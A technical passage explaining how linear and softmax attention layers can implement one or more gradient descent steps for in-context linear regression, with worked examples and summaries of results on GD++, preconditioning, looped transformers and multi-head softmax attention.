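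A zero start is a sensible choice if the tasks have nothing in common. If they do, it wastes what training could have taught the network about them. Zhang, Wu and Bartlett (2024), in *In-Context Learning of a Linear Transformer Block*, studied this case by drawing each task's true weights from a normal distribution with mean β*, where β* is the part that all tasks share. The inputs were also normally distributed, with mean zero. They proved that the best possible linear attention layer then has a larger average squared error than the same layer followed by a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which is another name for a transformer's feed-forward network. With N context examples, the difference is at least

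2/(3(N + 1)) × the average of (β*·x)²

It shrinks as the prompt gets longer, but no choice of attention weights removes it.

The MLP in this theorem has no nonlinearity. It is just a matrix that acts on each token after attention, and its bottom row is (β, 1), where β is the starting point for the step. Attention, for its part, uses the values (−xᵢ, yᵢ), so it subtracts a weighted sum of inputs from the query's x part while adding the same weighted sum of labels to its label slot. Take β = (1, 1) in the running example, with a zero in the query's slot:

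1. The dot products are 1 and 3, so attention changes the x part from (1, 2) to (1, 2) − ½[(1, 0) + 3·(1, 1)] = (−1, 0.5).
2. It changes the label slot from 0 to ½(2·1 + 3·3) = 5.5.
3. The MLP multiplies the x part by β, which gives −0.5, and adds it to the label slot. The result is 5.

That is the prediction of one gradient step from (1, 1), with no change of sign needed. In general the block computes

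β·x_q + (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − β·xᵢ)(x_qᵀ Γ xᵢ)

where Γ is a matrix that takes the place of the learning rate, so that the step can be longer in some directions than in others. (A linear map placed before attention would work too. If it replaces every label slot y with y − W₀x, the context examples hold their residuals and the query holds −W₀x_q, as the original construction requires.)

For data of this kind, Zhang and colleagues also proved that no weights for the block give a lower average error than the best one-step predictor. Every block that reaches this minimum computes the same function of the prompt, one gradient step starting from β*. An existence proof alone would not rule out that other weights do better.

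Suppose there are 20 input coordinates and 40 noiseless examples, β* = (10, …, 10), and every input and every true weight has variance one. The formulas of Zhang and colleagues give an average squared error of about 6.9 for the best block and at least 39 for the best attention layer without an MLP. Ignoring the examples and always predicting β*·x would give an error of 20. The attention layer does worse than this fixed rule, even though it uses the examples, because it cannot express the rule.

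They trained six-layer GPT-2 models on tasks with these dimensions:

| Mean of the true weights | Loss with MLPs | Loss without MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| (0, …, 0) | 0.003 | 0.024 |
| (10, …, 10) | 0.013 | 8.871 |

These models use softmax attention in several layers, so the theorem doesn't cover them. Removing the MLPs also makes a model smaller, which could raise its loss by itself. But removing them did little harm when the mean was zero, so model size probably doesn't explain the 8.871.

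### Gradient steps on learned features

So far the implicit model has been linear in x, and few interesting functions are. Proposition 2 of von Oswald and colleagues puts an MLP before attention instead of after it. The MLP, together with its skip connection, changes each token from (x, y) to (m(x), y), and attention then does exactly what it did before, with m(x) in place of x. The layer takes a gradient step on

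(1/2N) Σᵢ ‖W m(xᵢ) − yᵢ‖²

The implicit model is still linear in W, but as a function of x it can be any linear combination of the features m(x). The MLP's weights are fixed after training, so every prompt uses the same feature map m, and only W depends on the examples in the prompt.

A small case shows how much this adds. Let x be a single number and let the context examples be x = −1 and x = 1, both with label 1, as they would be for the rule y = x². Without features, one step from zero with η = 1 averages yᵢxᵢ to zero, so the layer predicts 0 for every query. Now let the MLP write x² into a spare entry of the token, so that m(x) = (x, x²). The average of yᵢm(xᵢ) is (0, 1), and the prediction for a query x is x², which is correct everywhere. If the labels are −1 and 1 instead, the average is (1, 0) and the same network predicts x. (The example suits a single step because the two features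 are uncorrelated and each has a mean square of one. A real MLP would also only approximate x², and only over a limited range.)

Von Oswald and colleagues tried this on sine waves of varying amplitude and phase, with ten points of one wave in each prompt. They embedded each point in 40 dimensions and passed it through an MLP with 160 hidden units. In one network they trained the attention layer along with everything else, and in a control they fixed it to the gradient-descent construction and trained only the parts before it. The two networks made very similar predictions, both before and after the attention layer. This tests Proposition 2 only approximately, because the MLP also took the labels as input and could change them, which the proposition rules out.

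*In-Context Optimization for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) extends the one-step construction to retrieval, where a system fetches documents and gives them to a language model along with the question. The paper's simplified predictor is W₁x₁ + W₂x₂, with x₁ computed from the question and x₂ from the documents. The paper proves that one linear attention layer can take a gradient step on both matrices together. Mathematically, this is Proposition 1 with a longer input, because the predictor is a single matrix [W₁, W₂] applied to x₁ and x₂ stacked into one vector.

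Li and colleagues' experiments on real data are more informative about features. They added MLPs, trained on four public regression datasets, and compared the result with a gradient-descent predictor. The two agreed closely on bike-rental data, with every feature rescaled to a fixed range. They agreed less well on California house data, which Li and colleagues attributed to skewed features, whose extreme values have an outsized effect on dot products. They present the construction as a guide to designing adaptation methods and "not as a literal model of LLM computation".

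### One step from zero is a kernel smoother

With W₀ = 0, the prediction after one step is the familiar sum of labels weighted by dot products, now taken between features:

ŷ = (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ k(xᵢ, x_q), where k(x, x′) = m(x)·m(x′)

The function k is a kernel, a measure of similarity that equals a dot product of feature vectors. Without an MLP, it is x·x′. Statisticians have used sums of labels weighted by similarity to the query since the 1960s, a method called kernel smoothing. Von Oswald and colleagues state the equivalence, leaving out the constant η/N. *Why Transformers Struggle with Distribution-Independent In-Context Learning* (2025) derives the same prediction from the same layer and describes it as linear kernel regression.

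The gradient step only loosely matches the classical smoother. The 1964 Nadaraya–Watson estimator divides by the sum of the weights, so with positive weights it gives a weighted average of the labels. In the running example that average is 11/4 = 2.75, while the gradient step gives 5.5, which is outside the range of the labels. A classical smoother also gives the most weight to examples near the query, whereas the dot product gives more weight to long input vectors, even if they are far from the query, and negative weight to any that point away from it.

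The equivalence still makes "gradient descent" a weaker description of a single layer than it sounds. When the weights start at zero, every initial prediction is zero, so the residuals in the first step are just the labels. A one-layer network that computes this sum can be described as taking a gradient step or as averaging labels by similarity, and no experiment on its outputs could tell the two apart, since they are the same function. From a nonzero start, the sum runs over yᵢ − W₀xᵢ, which a smoother that uses only the labels can't produce. The same is true at a second step, when the label slots hold residuals. Von Oswald and colleagues make a related point when they call the smoothing view limited and say that it comes from looking at only one layer.

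### A gradient step from full transformer layers

Akyürek and colleagues had a different aim in their own gradient construction, which they published at about the same time. They wanted to stay with the standard transformer, including softmax, layer normalisation and MLPs, and with x and y in separate tokens. They began by showing that a single layer can perform any one of four operations:

- **mov** copies entries from one token to a later one
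- **mul** multiplies two matrices stored in the same token
- **div** divides some entries of a token by the absolute value of another
- **aff** applies a fixed linear map, plus a constant, to entries of a token

Their Theorem 1 then chains these operations into one gradient step on one context example. The table shows the chain applied to the first example of the running dataset, x₁ = (1, 0) with label 2, and the resulting prediction for the next input, (1, 1). Their loss is the squared error without the factor ½, so a step multiplies the gradient term x(w·x − y) by 2α, where α is the learning rate. Here w starts at (0, 0) and 2α = 1. Their version also includes weight decay, which pulls w towards zero, but the example omits it.

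| Layer | Operation | Effect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | mov | copy x₁ into the token that holds y₁ | (1, 0) |
| 2 | aff | compute the prediction w·x₁ | 0 |
| 3 | aff | subtract the label | −2 |
| 4 | mul | multiply by x₁ | (−2, 0) |
| 5 | aff | write the starting weights w into the token | (0, 0) |
| 6 | aff | include weight decay | (−2, 0) |
| 7 | aff | take the step to get the new weights w′ | (2, 0) |
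| 8 | mov | copy w′ into the next input's token | (2, 0) |
| 9 | mul | compute the prediction w′·x₂ | 2 |

The chain does not use div, which Akyürek and colleagues need for a second construction that inverts a matrix. Layer 5 also sets the starting point. The network stores w as a constant and writes it into the tokens, so a nonzero start requires nothing extra.

Attention plays a much smaller part here than in Proposition 1. It only fetches entries from other tokens. Position information in each token makes one dot product so much larger than the rest that the softmax puts nearly all its weight on a single token. The multiplication of data by data takes place in the MLP, and it relies on a property of the GeLU, a smooth activation function that many transformers use. Near zero the GeLU is a straight line plus a multiple of x², which makes the following approximation possible:

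ab ≈ √(π/2) · (GeLU(a + b) − GeLU(a) − GeLU(b))

For a = b = 0.1 this gives 0.0099, close to the true product of 0.01. For a = b = 1 it gives 0.34 instead of 1. The network therefore has to shrink its numbers before multiplying and enlarge the result afterwards. The other operations instead add a large constant to their inputs, because the GeLU is almost exactly the identity for large inputs. As a result, the gradient step is approximate, though Akyürek and colleagues can make it as accurate as the machine's number format allows.

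Nine layers process one example, so the number of layers grows in proportion to the number of examples. This construction performs stochastic gradient descent, which updates the weights after each example, whereas Proposition 1 averages over all the examples in one layer. The two methods give different predictions. With weights w′ = (2, 0) after the first example, the second example has a residual of 1, so the weights become (3, 1). The prediction for the query (1, 2) is then 5, compared with 5.5 for a single step on both examples.

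Von Oswald and colleagues call their construction much simpler than the one by Akyürek and colleagues, and it is, because they remove the softmax and assume that each token already holds a matching x and y. The two constructions would also produce different activations. In the one by Akyürek and colleagues, some tokens contain the updated weight vector, which a probe trained on the activations could read out. In Proposition 1, a researcher should find residuals where the labels used to be, and no token containing a weight vector.

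## Stacked and looped layers for repeated and preconditioned steps

One layer of the construction leaves the inputs of the two context examples unchanged and replaces their labels with −0.5 and −1, the residuals under the new implicit weights (2.5, 1.5). Each token is still an input paired with a number to fit, so a second layer with the same matrices can repeat the operation. Starting from zero weights, the first layer used the sum (η/N) Σᵢ yᵢxᵢᵀ. The second uses the same sum with residuals in place of labels. This is the gradient step at (2.5, 1.5), because the gradient depends on W only through the residuals.

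The second layer moves the query's slot from −5.5 to −3.75, which matches the second step worked out earlier in the dual form. Further layers continue in the same way:

| Layers | Slot of x₁ | Slot of x₂ | Query's slot | Implicit weights | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 3 | 0 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 1 | −0.5 | −1 | −5.5 | (2.5, 1.5) | 5.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −3.75 | (1.75, 1) | 3.75 |
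| 3 | 0 | −0.125 | −4.25 | (2, 1.125) | 4.25 |
| 4 | 0.0625 | 0 | −4.0625 | (1.9375, 1.0625) | 4.0625 |

Von Oswald and colleagues stack their layer like this and flip the sign of the query's slot only once, after the last layer.

The number of layers such a network needs depends on the inputs. Let S = (1/N) Σᵢ xᵢxᵢᵀ be the covariance matrix of the context inputs (without subtracting their mean). If a linear rule w produced the labels, each step multiplies the error W − w by I − ηS. In the example, S = [1, 0.5; 0.5, 0.5] has eigenvalues 1.31 and 0.19. With η = 1, a step multiplies one component of the error by −0.31 and the other by 0.81, so the second component soon makes up most of the error. A larger η would shrink the second component faster, but above η = 1.53 the first component grows.

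The condition number, which is the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, is 6.9 here. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent for In-context Learning?* that the number of steps, and therefore the number of layers, grows in proportion to the condition number. A condition number in the thousands would require a very deep network.

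### A preconditioner in the keys and query vectors

The standard remedy is to multiply the gradient by a matrix, the preconditioner, that lengthens the step in slow directions and shortens it in fast ones. Attention has a natural place for this matrix. Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, give layer ℓ the products

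- P W_V = [0, 0; 0, 1]
- W_Kᵀ W_Q = [−A_ℓ, 0; 0, 0]

and divide the attention output by N. The weight on example i is then −xᵢᵀA_ℓxⱼ instead of a plain dot product. Choosing A_ℓ = ηI gives the earlier construction with its minus sign in a different place.

Their Lemma 1 states that a stack of these layers takes one preconditioned gradient step per layer, starting from W₀ = 0:

W_{ℓ+1} = W_ℓ − ∇L(W_ℓ) A_ℓ

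W is a row vector here, so the preconditioner multiplies it from the right. The proof shows by induction that after ℓ layers, each context example's slot holds yⱼ − W_ℓxⱼ and the query's slot holds −W_ℓx_q.

Before the first layer, W₀ = 0 and the slots hold yⱼ and 0, as claimed. Suppose the claim is true after ℓ layers. The next layer subtracts from slot j the amount

(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − W_ℓxᵢ) xᵢᵀ A_ℓ xⱼ = −∇L(W_ℓ) A_ℓ xⱼ = (W_{ℓ+1} − W_ℓ) xⱼ

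The slot becomes yⱼ − W_ℓxⱼ − (W_{ℓ+1} − W_ℓ)xⱼ = yⱼ − W_{ℓ+1}xⱼ. The query case follows from the same calculation with the label set to zero. The upper row of P W_V is all zeros, so the inputs stay unchanged and the same argument applies to the next layer. The printed proof by Ahn and colleagues is longer, and its last lines contain a stray factor of 1/n that is absent from the lemma.

On the running example, the ideal preconditioner is the inverse of S, which is A = [2, −2; −2, 4]. The average of yᵢxᵢ is (2.5, 1.5), and multiplying it by A gives the true rule, (2, 1), in one step. In the attention layer, A turns the query (1, 2) into (−2, 6), whose dot products with the two inputs are −2 and 4. The prediction is (2·(−2) + 3·4)/2 = 4.

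This worked because A was chosen after looking at the prompt. A real network can't choose A_ℓ this way, because A_ℓ is part of its weights. Suppose the next prompt has the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), with labels 2 and 1 from the same rule. The average of yᵢxᵢ is (1, 0.5), the same A turns it into (1, 0), and the prediction for the query is 1. A plain step with η = 1 would have given 2, so the preconditioner made the answer worse. Repeating the layer doesn't help, because one component of the error grows by a factor of 1.62 per layer.

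A fixed A_ℓ can at best suit prompts on average. If the inputs come from a distribution with covariance Σ, the obvious choice is Σ⁻¹, since S is close to Σ in a long prompt, though not in a short one. With five coordinates, 20 examples and Σ = I, the eigenvalues of S lie roughly between 0.25 and 2.25, by a standard result from random-matrix theory. This leaves a condition number of up to about 9 that no fixed A_ℓ can remove.

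### GD++ and the condition number

A layer can adapt to the individual prompt if it changes the inputs as well as the labels. Von Oswald and colleagues call the resulting algorithm GD++. W_K and W_Q stay as in the one-step construction, and the other two matrices change:

- W_V = [I, 0; W₀, −I]
- P = [−γI, 0; 0, η/N]

The value of example i is now (xᵢ, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ), so it carries the input along with minus the residual. The label slots change as before. The upper part of each token becomes

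xⱼ ← xⱼ − γ Σᵢ xᵢ (xᵢ·xⱼ) = (I − γXXᵀ) xⱼ

where X is the matrix whose columns are the context inputs. Write H for I − γXXᵀ. Every token goes through the same H, including the query.

It takes a second layer to see what this achieves. Start from W₀ = 0. The second layer receives the residuals under W₁ along with the inputs Hxᵢ, and it subtracts (η/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ − W₁xᵢ)(Hxᵢ)ᵀHxⱼ from slot j. In terms of the original inputs, that is the step

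W₂ = W₁ − η ∇L(W₁) H²

So H² is a preconditioner, and the first layer computed it from the prompt. The only new fixed number in the weights is γ.

In the running example, γ = ¼ gives H = [0.5, −0.25; −0.25, 0.75]. The inputs (1, 0) and (1, 1) become (0.5, −0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), which are orthogonal and equally long. Their condition number is 1, down from 6.9. The query becomes (0, 1.25). If the second layer has η = 6.4, it removes both residuals completely and moves the query's slot from −5.5 to −4, the correct answer with its sign reversed. (I.e. two layers solve the problem exactly. But γ and η were picked for this prompt, and with only two coordinates, two plain steps with well-chosen learning rates could do the same.)

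In general, if λ is an eigenvalue of XXᵀ, it becomes

λ(1 − γλ)² = λ − 2γλ² + γ²λ³

after the transformation. Small eigenvalues hardly change while large ones shrink, provided that γλ stays below 1. An eigenvalue close to 1/γ would end up near zero, and the condition number would explode.

Von Oswald and colleagues extracted γ from four trained two-layer networks, one for each prompt length, that used the same weights in both layers. They also recorded the smallest and largest eigenvalues of XXᵀ over 10,000 prompts. The last two columns below come from applying the formula to the whole range between those extremes, so they bound the condition number for any prompt whose eigenvalues fall within it.

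| Context examples | Fitted γ | Range of eigenvalues | Condition number before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.179 | about 0 to 4.6 | very large | very large |
| 25 | 0.099 | 0.097 to 7.7 | 80 | 16 |
| 50 | 0.056 | 0.67 to 10.8 | 16 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 0.029 | 2.9 to 17.2 | 6.0 | 2.1 |

In all four cases the largest eigenvalue is below 1/γ. The fitted γ falls as prompts get longer, as it must, because XXᵀ is a sum rather than an average. Von Oswald and colleagues hypothesize that GD++ is faster because it changes the condition number. They calculate a slightly larger γ than the trained value, and attribute the difference to ignoring how the eigenvalues are distributed between the smallest and largest.

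Vladymyrov, Sandler and colleagues (2024), in *Linear Transformers are Versatile In-Context Learners*, proved a much stronger statement about speed. If the eigenvalues of XXᵀ lie in a known range with condition number κ, GD++ with suitable settings reaches relative accuracy ε in a number of layers of order

log κ + log log(1/ε)

Plain gradient descent needs a number of layers proportional to κ. The double logarithm means the number of correct digits roughly doubles with each layer, as in Newton's method.

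The doubling follows from the eigenvalue formula λ(1 − γλ)², which is flat at its peak, λ = 1/(3γ). An eigenvalue that differs from the peak by a small fraction δ ends up a fraction ¾δ² below the new maximum. If each layer's γ puts the peak in the right place, a spread of 10% shrinks to 0.75% after one layer and to about 0.004% after the next. One ordinary gradient step then finishes the regression.

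### How GD++ was found

GD++ began as a description of a trained network. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a looped transformer, which applied the same linear attention layer twice, on prompts of 10 examples, each with 10 input coordinates and a noiseless label. The trained network had a lower error than two steps of plain gradient descent with a tuned learning rate, and its predictions moved away from those of plain descent as training went on. Adding γ to gradient descent made its predictions agree with the network's, both on prompts like those in training and on prompts with rescaled inputs. Averaging the trained weights with the constructed ones, after correcting for scale, gave a network that behaved almost the same.

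A network with five separate layers also matched GD++, but only with a different η and γ for each layer, ten parameters in all. The weight averaging failed because the scales of successive layers can compensate for one another, and the simple correction did not align them. The evidence for five layers is therefore agreement between outputs, which is weaker than agreement between weights.

The same group took a single layer trained to be applied once and applied it repeatedly. Without scaling the updates, it soon diverged, as did gradient descent with the learning rate that was best for one step. When they multiplied each update by 0.75, both methods reduced the loss steadily for 50 repetitions. A learning rate that gives the lowest average error after one step can be too large for some prompts, and repetition then amplifies the errors on those prompts.

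### Critical points of the training loss

Ahn and colleagues studied whether these weights minimize the training loss. They proved that preconditioned gradient descent is optimal for one layer, but their results for more layers are weaker.

Theorem 2 applies to two layers of the form used in Lemma 1, with A₁ and A₂ symmetric. The inputs and true weights are drawn from a standard normal distribution. Among networks of this form, some pair of diagonal matrices minimises the training loss, but networks of other forms might achieve a lower loss. With these diagonal matrices, the network takes two gradient steps with a separate learning rate for each coordinate.

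Theorem 3 allows any number of layers and any input covariance Σ, and it gives the task weights the covariance Σ⁻¹. This matches a setting where the inputs and weights are initially uncorrelated, but the network receives only a distorted version of the inputs, with the original labels. The weights that fit the distorted inputs then have the inverse of those inputs' covariance. A preconditioner A_ℓ = a_ℓΣ⁻¹, with a number a_ℓ for each layer, undoes the distortion.

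The theorem guarantees that there are weights of exactly this kind at which the gradient of the training loss is arbitrarily close to zero. The proof follows a path that stays within this set and lowers the loss at least as fast as gradient descent would. Since the loss can't fall below zero, the gradient must become small somewhere along the path. Such a point need not be even a local minimum, and Ahn and colleagues note that an exact critical point might not exist in the set. Theorem 4 extends the result to layers that also transform the inputs, using a matrix B_ℓ in the upper left of P W_V. The corresponding weights are A_ℓ = a_ℓΣ⁻¹ and B_ℓ = b_ℓI. When Σ = I, these weights implement GD++, apart from the step sizes.

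The experiments tested both theorems on three-layer networks with five input coordinates. The eigenvalues of Σ were 1, 1, 1, 0.25 and 0.0625, and each of five runs used a different random rotation.

| | Theorem 3 | Theorem 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Context examples | 20 | 10 |
| Trained matrices | A₀, A₁, A₂ | A₀, A₁, A₂, B₀, B₁ |
| Training loss | close to 0 | appeared to approach 0 |
| A matrices, up to scale | approached Σ⁻¹ | approached Σ⁻¹ |
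| B matrices, up to scale | none | approached I |

B₂ is missing because nothing uses the inputs after the last layer. In the first experiment, the distance between each A_ℓ and a multiple of the identity did not shrink during training, so the trained layers were not doing plain gradient descent. In the second experiment, the later layers took larger steps than the earlier ones. Ahn and colleagues attribute this to the later inputs being better conditioned. The learning rate in the running example also increased, from 1 to 6.4.

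As Ahn and colleagues say, a loss near zero suggests that these points are global minima, but the evidence comes from only ten runs. The experiments also fixed all the other blocks at 0 or 1, so they show which preconditioner training learns when the network already has the structure of gradient descent. They don't show that training finds that structure.

The minimum can't be unique either. When every A_ℓ is a multiple of Σ⁻¹ and the inputs stay fixed, each layer multiplies the error by I − a_ℓSΣ⁻¹. These factors commute, so the order of the layers makes no difference. Ahn and colleagues prove that swapping any two layers leaves the training loss unchanged. Three layers with different step sizes can therefore appear in six orders with the same training loss.

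### One layer applied many times

Looping removes this ambiguity, because there is only one A to find. Gatmiry and colleagues studied a linear attention layer applied K times, with the same noiseless data as in Theorem 3 and with more examples than coordinates. They restricted P W_V to a last row (u, 1), where u is a vector that training can choose, and W_Kᵀ W_Q to a single block A. For this network they could describe the global minimum of the training loss:

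- u is exactly zero, so the network takes K steps of preconditioned gradient descent and does nothing else.
- A lies between (1 − c)Σ⁻¹ and (1 + c)Σ⁻¹, in the sense that matrices compare by their eigenvalues, where c = 8(8Kd²/√N)^{1/(2K)} and d is the number of coordinates.

This result was missing for ordinary stacks. Intuitively, K steps multiply the error by (I − SA)^K, which is zero if A = S⁻¹. Σ⁻¹ is the closest fixed substitute for S⁻¹ over all prompts.

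The theorem requires impractically long prompts, though. √N must be at least 8Kd²·4^K, which for two loops and ten coordinates means about 655 million examples per prompt. Even then c = 4, so the lower limit on A is uninformative. Guaranteeing that A is within 50% of Σ⁻¹ would take about 10¹⁶ examples. *Context Collapse* (2026) worked out the case of two loops and two coordinates, and again the optimal A tends to Σ⁻¹ as the prompt grows.

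Gatmiry and colleagues also proved that training can reach the minimum, which they describe as the first such result beyond one layer. The setting is narrower: Σ = I, u held at zero, and gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. The training loss isn't convex in A, so in principle training could get stuck. They ruled this out with a lower bound on the gradient:

‖gradient‖² ≥ (1/16) · (training loss)^{(2K−1)/K}

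The bound holds whenever the loss is above a threshold that shrinks as prompts get longer, so the gradient can vanish only where the loss is small.

Their experiments used much shorter prompts than the theorem needs. In five dimensions, A came very close to the identity even when there were fewer examples than coordinates. In ten dimensions, a layer looped K times reached about the same loss as K separate layers. In von Oswald and colleagues' earlier experiments, however, a ten-loop network did worse than five separate layers. This may be because von Oswald's layers could also transform the inputs, which seems to benefit from a separate γ at each depth.

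Gatmiry and colleagues trained networks with two or five loops, then ran them for more loops than in training. The networks kept improving, including on inputs with a different covariance. The single layer, by contrast, diverged when repeated. Training through several loops probably discourages steps that are too large, because any growing error is multiplied at every pass.

The covariance can shift only within limits. A bound in the same paper covers prompts whose S lies between ζΣ and (2 − ζ)Σ for some ζ between 0 and 1, and within that range more loops reduce the error. Above 2Σ, a step overshoots by more than the error it corrects. The prompt with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) falls outside the range because its S has an eigenvalue of 2.62 relative to the covariance that the preconditioner assumes.

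*Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) improves the analysis of Gatmiry and colleagues and shows that the looped network can reach an arbitrarily small polynomial loss. The paper presents this as a separation between transformers with and without a loop. The separation can only apply to non-looped networks with fewer layers than the looped one has passes, because K layers with the same weights can always do the same computation as K passes through the loop.

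*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) trains one softmax layer to imitate a single gradient step on a classification loss, and applies the layer repeatedly only after training. *Context Collapse* reports experiments in which Liu Yang and colleagues trained looped transformers on sparse linear regression, decision trees and small neural networks. The looped models matched much deeper ordinary transformers, often with far fewer weights.

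Additional gradient steps don't always take one layer each. *In-context learning of closed form solution to simple linear regression task* (2026) constructs a network for fitting a straight line whose third layer completes the second gradient step. That layer uses inputs and labels with their averages subtracted, and the match with gradient descent is approximate and requires a large N.

### What every stack of linear attention computes

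All these constructions set most entries of the weight matrices to zero. Vladymyrov and colleagues asked what happens with arbitrary entries. They proved that for any weights whatever, as long as attention ignores the query's own token, the tokens after layer ℓ have the form

- context example: (M xᵢ + yᵢu, a yᵢ − w·xᵢ)
- query: (M x_q, −w·x_q)

The matrix M, the vectors u and w, and the number a depend on the layer and the whole prompt, often in complicated ways. But they are the same for every token, so the prediction at every layer is always a linear function of the query, with implicit weights w.

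This means that one can describe every linear transformer as updating a linear model, so the stacking picture is very general. It also means that finding such a model inside a trained network is no evidence of learning, as with the fast weights of a single layer. Training determines how w changes from layer to layer. The theorem also limits what these networks can compute. If the labels are a linear function of standard normal inputs and there are many examples, then with high probability every layer's label slots have a cosine similarity of at most 0.1 with the squares of the inputs' first coordinate.

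The changes in w become readable if the blocks of P W_V and W_Kᵀ W_Q are multiples of the identity. Four numbers then describe a layer:

- ω_yx controls the gradient step on the label slots.
- ω_xx controls the transformation of the inputs, with −γ as its value in GD++.
- ω_yy multiplies every label slot by 1 + ω_yy·(sum of the squared label slots).
- ω_xy adds to each input a multiple of its label times Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ.

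GD++ uses only the first two. With all four, the update of w resembles gradient descent with momentum, where each step also repeats part of the previous step, but the exact formula is more complicated.

The other two numbers become useful when the labels are noisy and the noise level varies between prompts. The best predictor for a known noise variance σ² is ridge regression, which adds the penalty σ²‖w‖² to the sum of squared errors. When the inputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, the ridge solution is approximately the least-squares solution multiplied by N/(N + σ²). With N = 20 examples, that factor is 0.95 for σ = 1 and 0.44 for σ = 5. A network therefore has to estimate the noise and shrink its answer more when the noise is larger.

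A negative ω_yy does this, since noisier labels have a larger sum of squares. Vladymyrov and colleagues proved that for two possible noise levels and very long prompts, two layers are enough to match the best ridge solution, with one taking a gradient step and the other rescaling. ω_xy acts less directly, by changing the length of the next gradient step. If its influence on the inputs is small, that length is multiplied by 1 + ω_xy Σᵢrᵢ², where rᵢ are the residuals of the least-squares fit. When ω_xy is negative, noisier prompts get shorter steps, which resembles early stopping, the common practice of ending training before a model fits the noise.

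They trained networks of one to seven layers on prompts with 20 examples and ten coordinates, drawing σ uniformly between 0 and a maximum of up to 7. For each setting they kept the best of five runs and compared it with three versions of ridge regression:

| Method | How it sets the noise level | Result |
|---|---|---|
| constant ridge | one value for all prompts | about equal to GD++ |
| adaptive ridge | estimate from each prompt's residuals | worse than four-layer networks once the maximum σ was 4 or more |
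| tuned adaptive ridge | the same, with a tuned cap and scale | matched or beaten by networks with five or more layers |

The networks in the last two rows, which used either all four numbers or full weight matrices, performed about equally well. Their results are strong given that they can't invert a matrix, as all three baselines do. An iterative version of adaptive ridge that avoids inversion took about 100 steps to converge. GD++ failed because, without ω_yy and ω_xy, it settled on a single noise level for all prompts. The other kinds of network also did this with two layers, and improved when a third was added.

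When σ took only the values 1 and 3 in training, networks with full matrices had lower error on those two noise levels, but the four-number networks did better on levels absent from training.

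## Softmax attention and gradient descent in function space

The stacks in the previous section use linear attention, but most transformers use softmax attention. A score is the dot product of a key with the query vector. In the running example, the query's scores are 1 and 3, and a softmax head outputs 2.88 instead of the gradient step's 5.5.

Larger scores can't close the gap, because the head can only output a weighted average of the labels 2 and 3. The projection matrix could multiply the output by about 1.9, but the same factor would apply to every prompt. If both labels were 2, the softmax head would output 2 for every query, while the gradient step's prediction would still change with the query.

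### Subtracting one head from another

von Oswald and colleagues proposed a repair that uses two heads. It relies on the approximation exp(s) ≈ 1 + s for small s, which makes the softmax nearly linear. Let sᵢ = xᵢ·x_q be the scores and s̄ their average over the N context examples, and suppose that a head multiplies every score by a small number ω. Its weight on example i is then

exp(ωsᵢ) / Σₗ exp(ωsₗ) ≈ (1 + ωsᵢ) / (N(1 + ωs̄)) ≈ (1/N)(1 + ω(sᵢ − s̄))

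and its output is approximately

ȳ + (ω/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)

where ȳ is the average label. The sum looks like a gradient step, but the average label is in the way, and it dominates when ω is small. Now add a head that uses −ω. It outputs the same average label, with the opposite sign on the sum. Subtracting its output from that of the first head leaves

(2ω/N) Σᵢ yᵢ(sᵢ − s̄)

and the projection matrices can supply the minus sign and rescale the result by η/(2ω).

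The derivation by von Oswald and colleagues ends with the plain scores sᵢ instead of sᵢ − s̄, because they assume that both heads divide by the same number. The two denominators are about N(1 + ωs̄) and N(1 − ωs̄), which agree only if s̄ is zero. Without that assumption, the heads compute

(η/N) Σᵢ yᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)·x_q

where x̄ is the average input. This is a gradient step from zero on inputs with their mean subtracted. It differs from the plain step by ηȳs̄, so the two agree for every query only if the inputs or the labels average to zero.

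In the running example they don't. The scores 1 and 3 become −1 and 1 after subtracting their mean, and with η = 1 the prediction is (−2 + 3)/2 = 0.5. This is 5 too low because centering the scores removes ȳs̄ = 2.5 × 2. Actual softmax heads give nearly the same result as the approximation. With ω = 0.1 they output 2.550 and 2.450, and the difference multiplied by 5 is 0.498. This example is an unusually bad case because it has only two inputs, both with positive coordinates. Most experiments draw inputs from a distribution with mean zero, so x̄ is small once the prompt contains enough examples.

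When von Oswald and colleagues trained a single softmax head on their regression tasks, it could not match the loss of one gradient step, even after they tuned its initialisation and learning rate. Adding a second head closed much of the gap but not all. Each trained head's W_Kᵀ W_Q had sizeable off-diagonal entries, but these almost cancelled when the two matrices were scaled by the heads' output weights and added, so the sum was close to diagonal.

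### What several heads learn

He, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified*, looked at the same question in more detail. They trained one-layer softmax models with different numbers of heads on prompts with 40 examples, five input coordinates and slightly noisy labels. The inputs had mean zero. In every model, two numbers were enough to describe what a trained head contributed to the prediction: a factor ω on its scores and a factor μ on its output. The whole layer computes

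ŷ = Σₕ μₕ Σᵢ yᵢ exp(ωₕsᵢ) / Σₗ exp(ωₕsₗ)

| Model | ω | μ |
|---|---|---|
| one head | 0.52 | 1.42 |
| two heads | 0.13 and −0.13 | 3.50 and −3.50 |
| four heads | 0.13 (one head), −0.13 (two heads), about 0 (one head) | about 3.5, −3.5 in total, about 0 |

The expansion for small scores explains the pattern. With any number of heads, the prediction contains the average label multiplied by Σₕμₕ and the centred sum multiplied by Σₕμₕωₕ. Training brought Σₕμₕ close to zero, which nearly removes the average label. The learning rate is Σₕμₕωₕ, which for two heads is 2 × 3.5 × 0.13 = 0.91. The value that minimises the expected error on data of this kind, calculated from the moments of normally distributed inputs, is about 0.88.

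The size of ω first rose during training and then fell, while μ on the positive heads kept growing. Smaller scores make the softmax closer to linear, so a pair of heads benefits from reducing ω and raising μ to compensate. A single head can't do this, because with a small ω it outputs little besides the average label.

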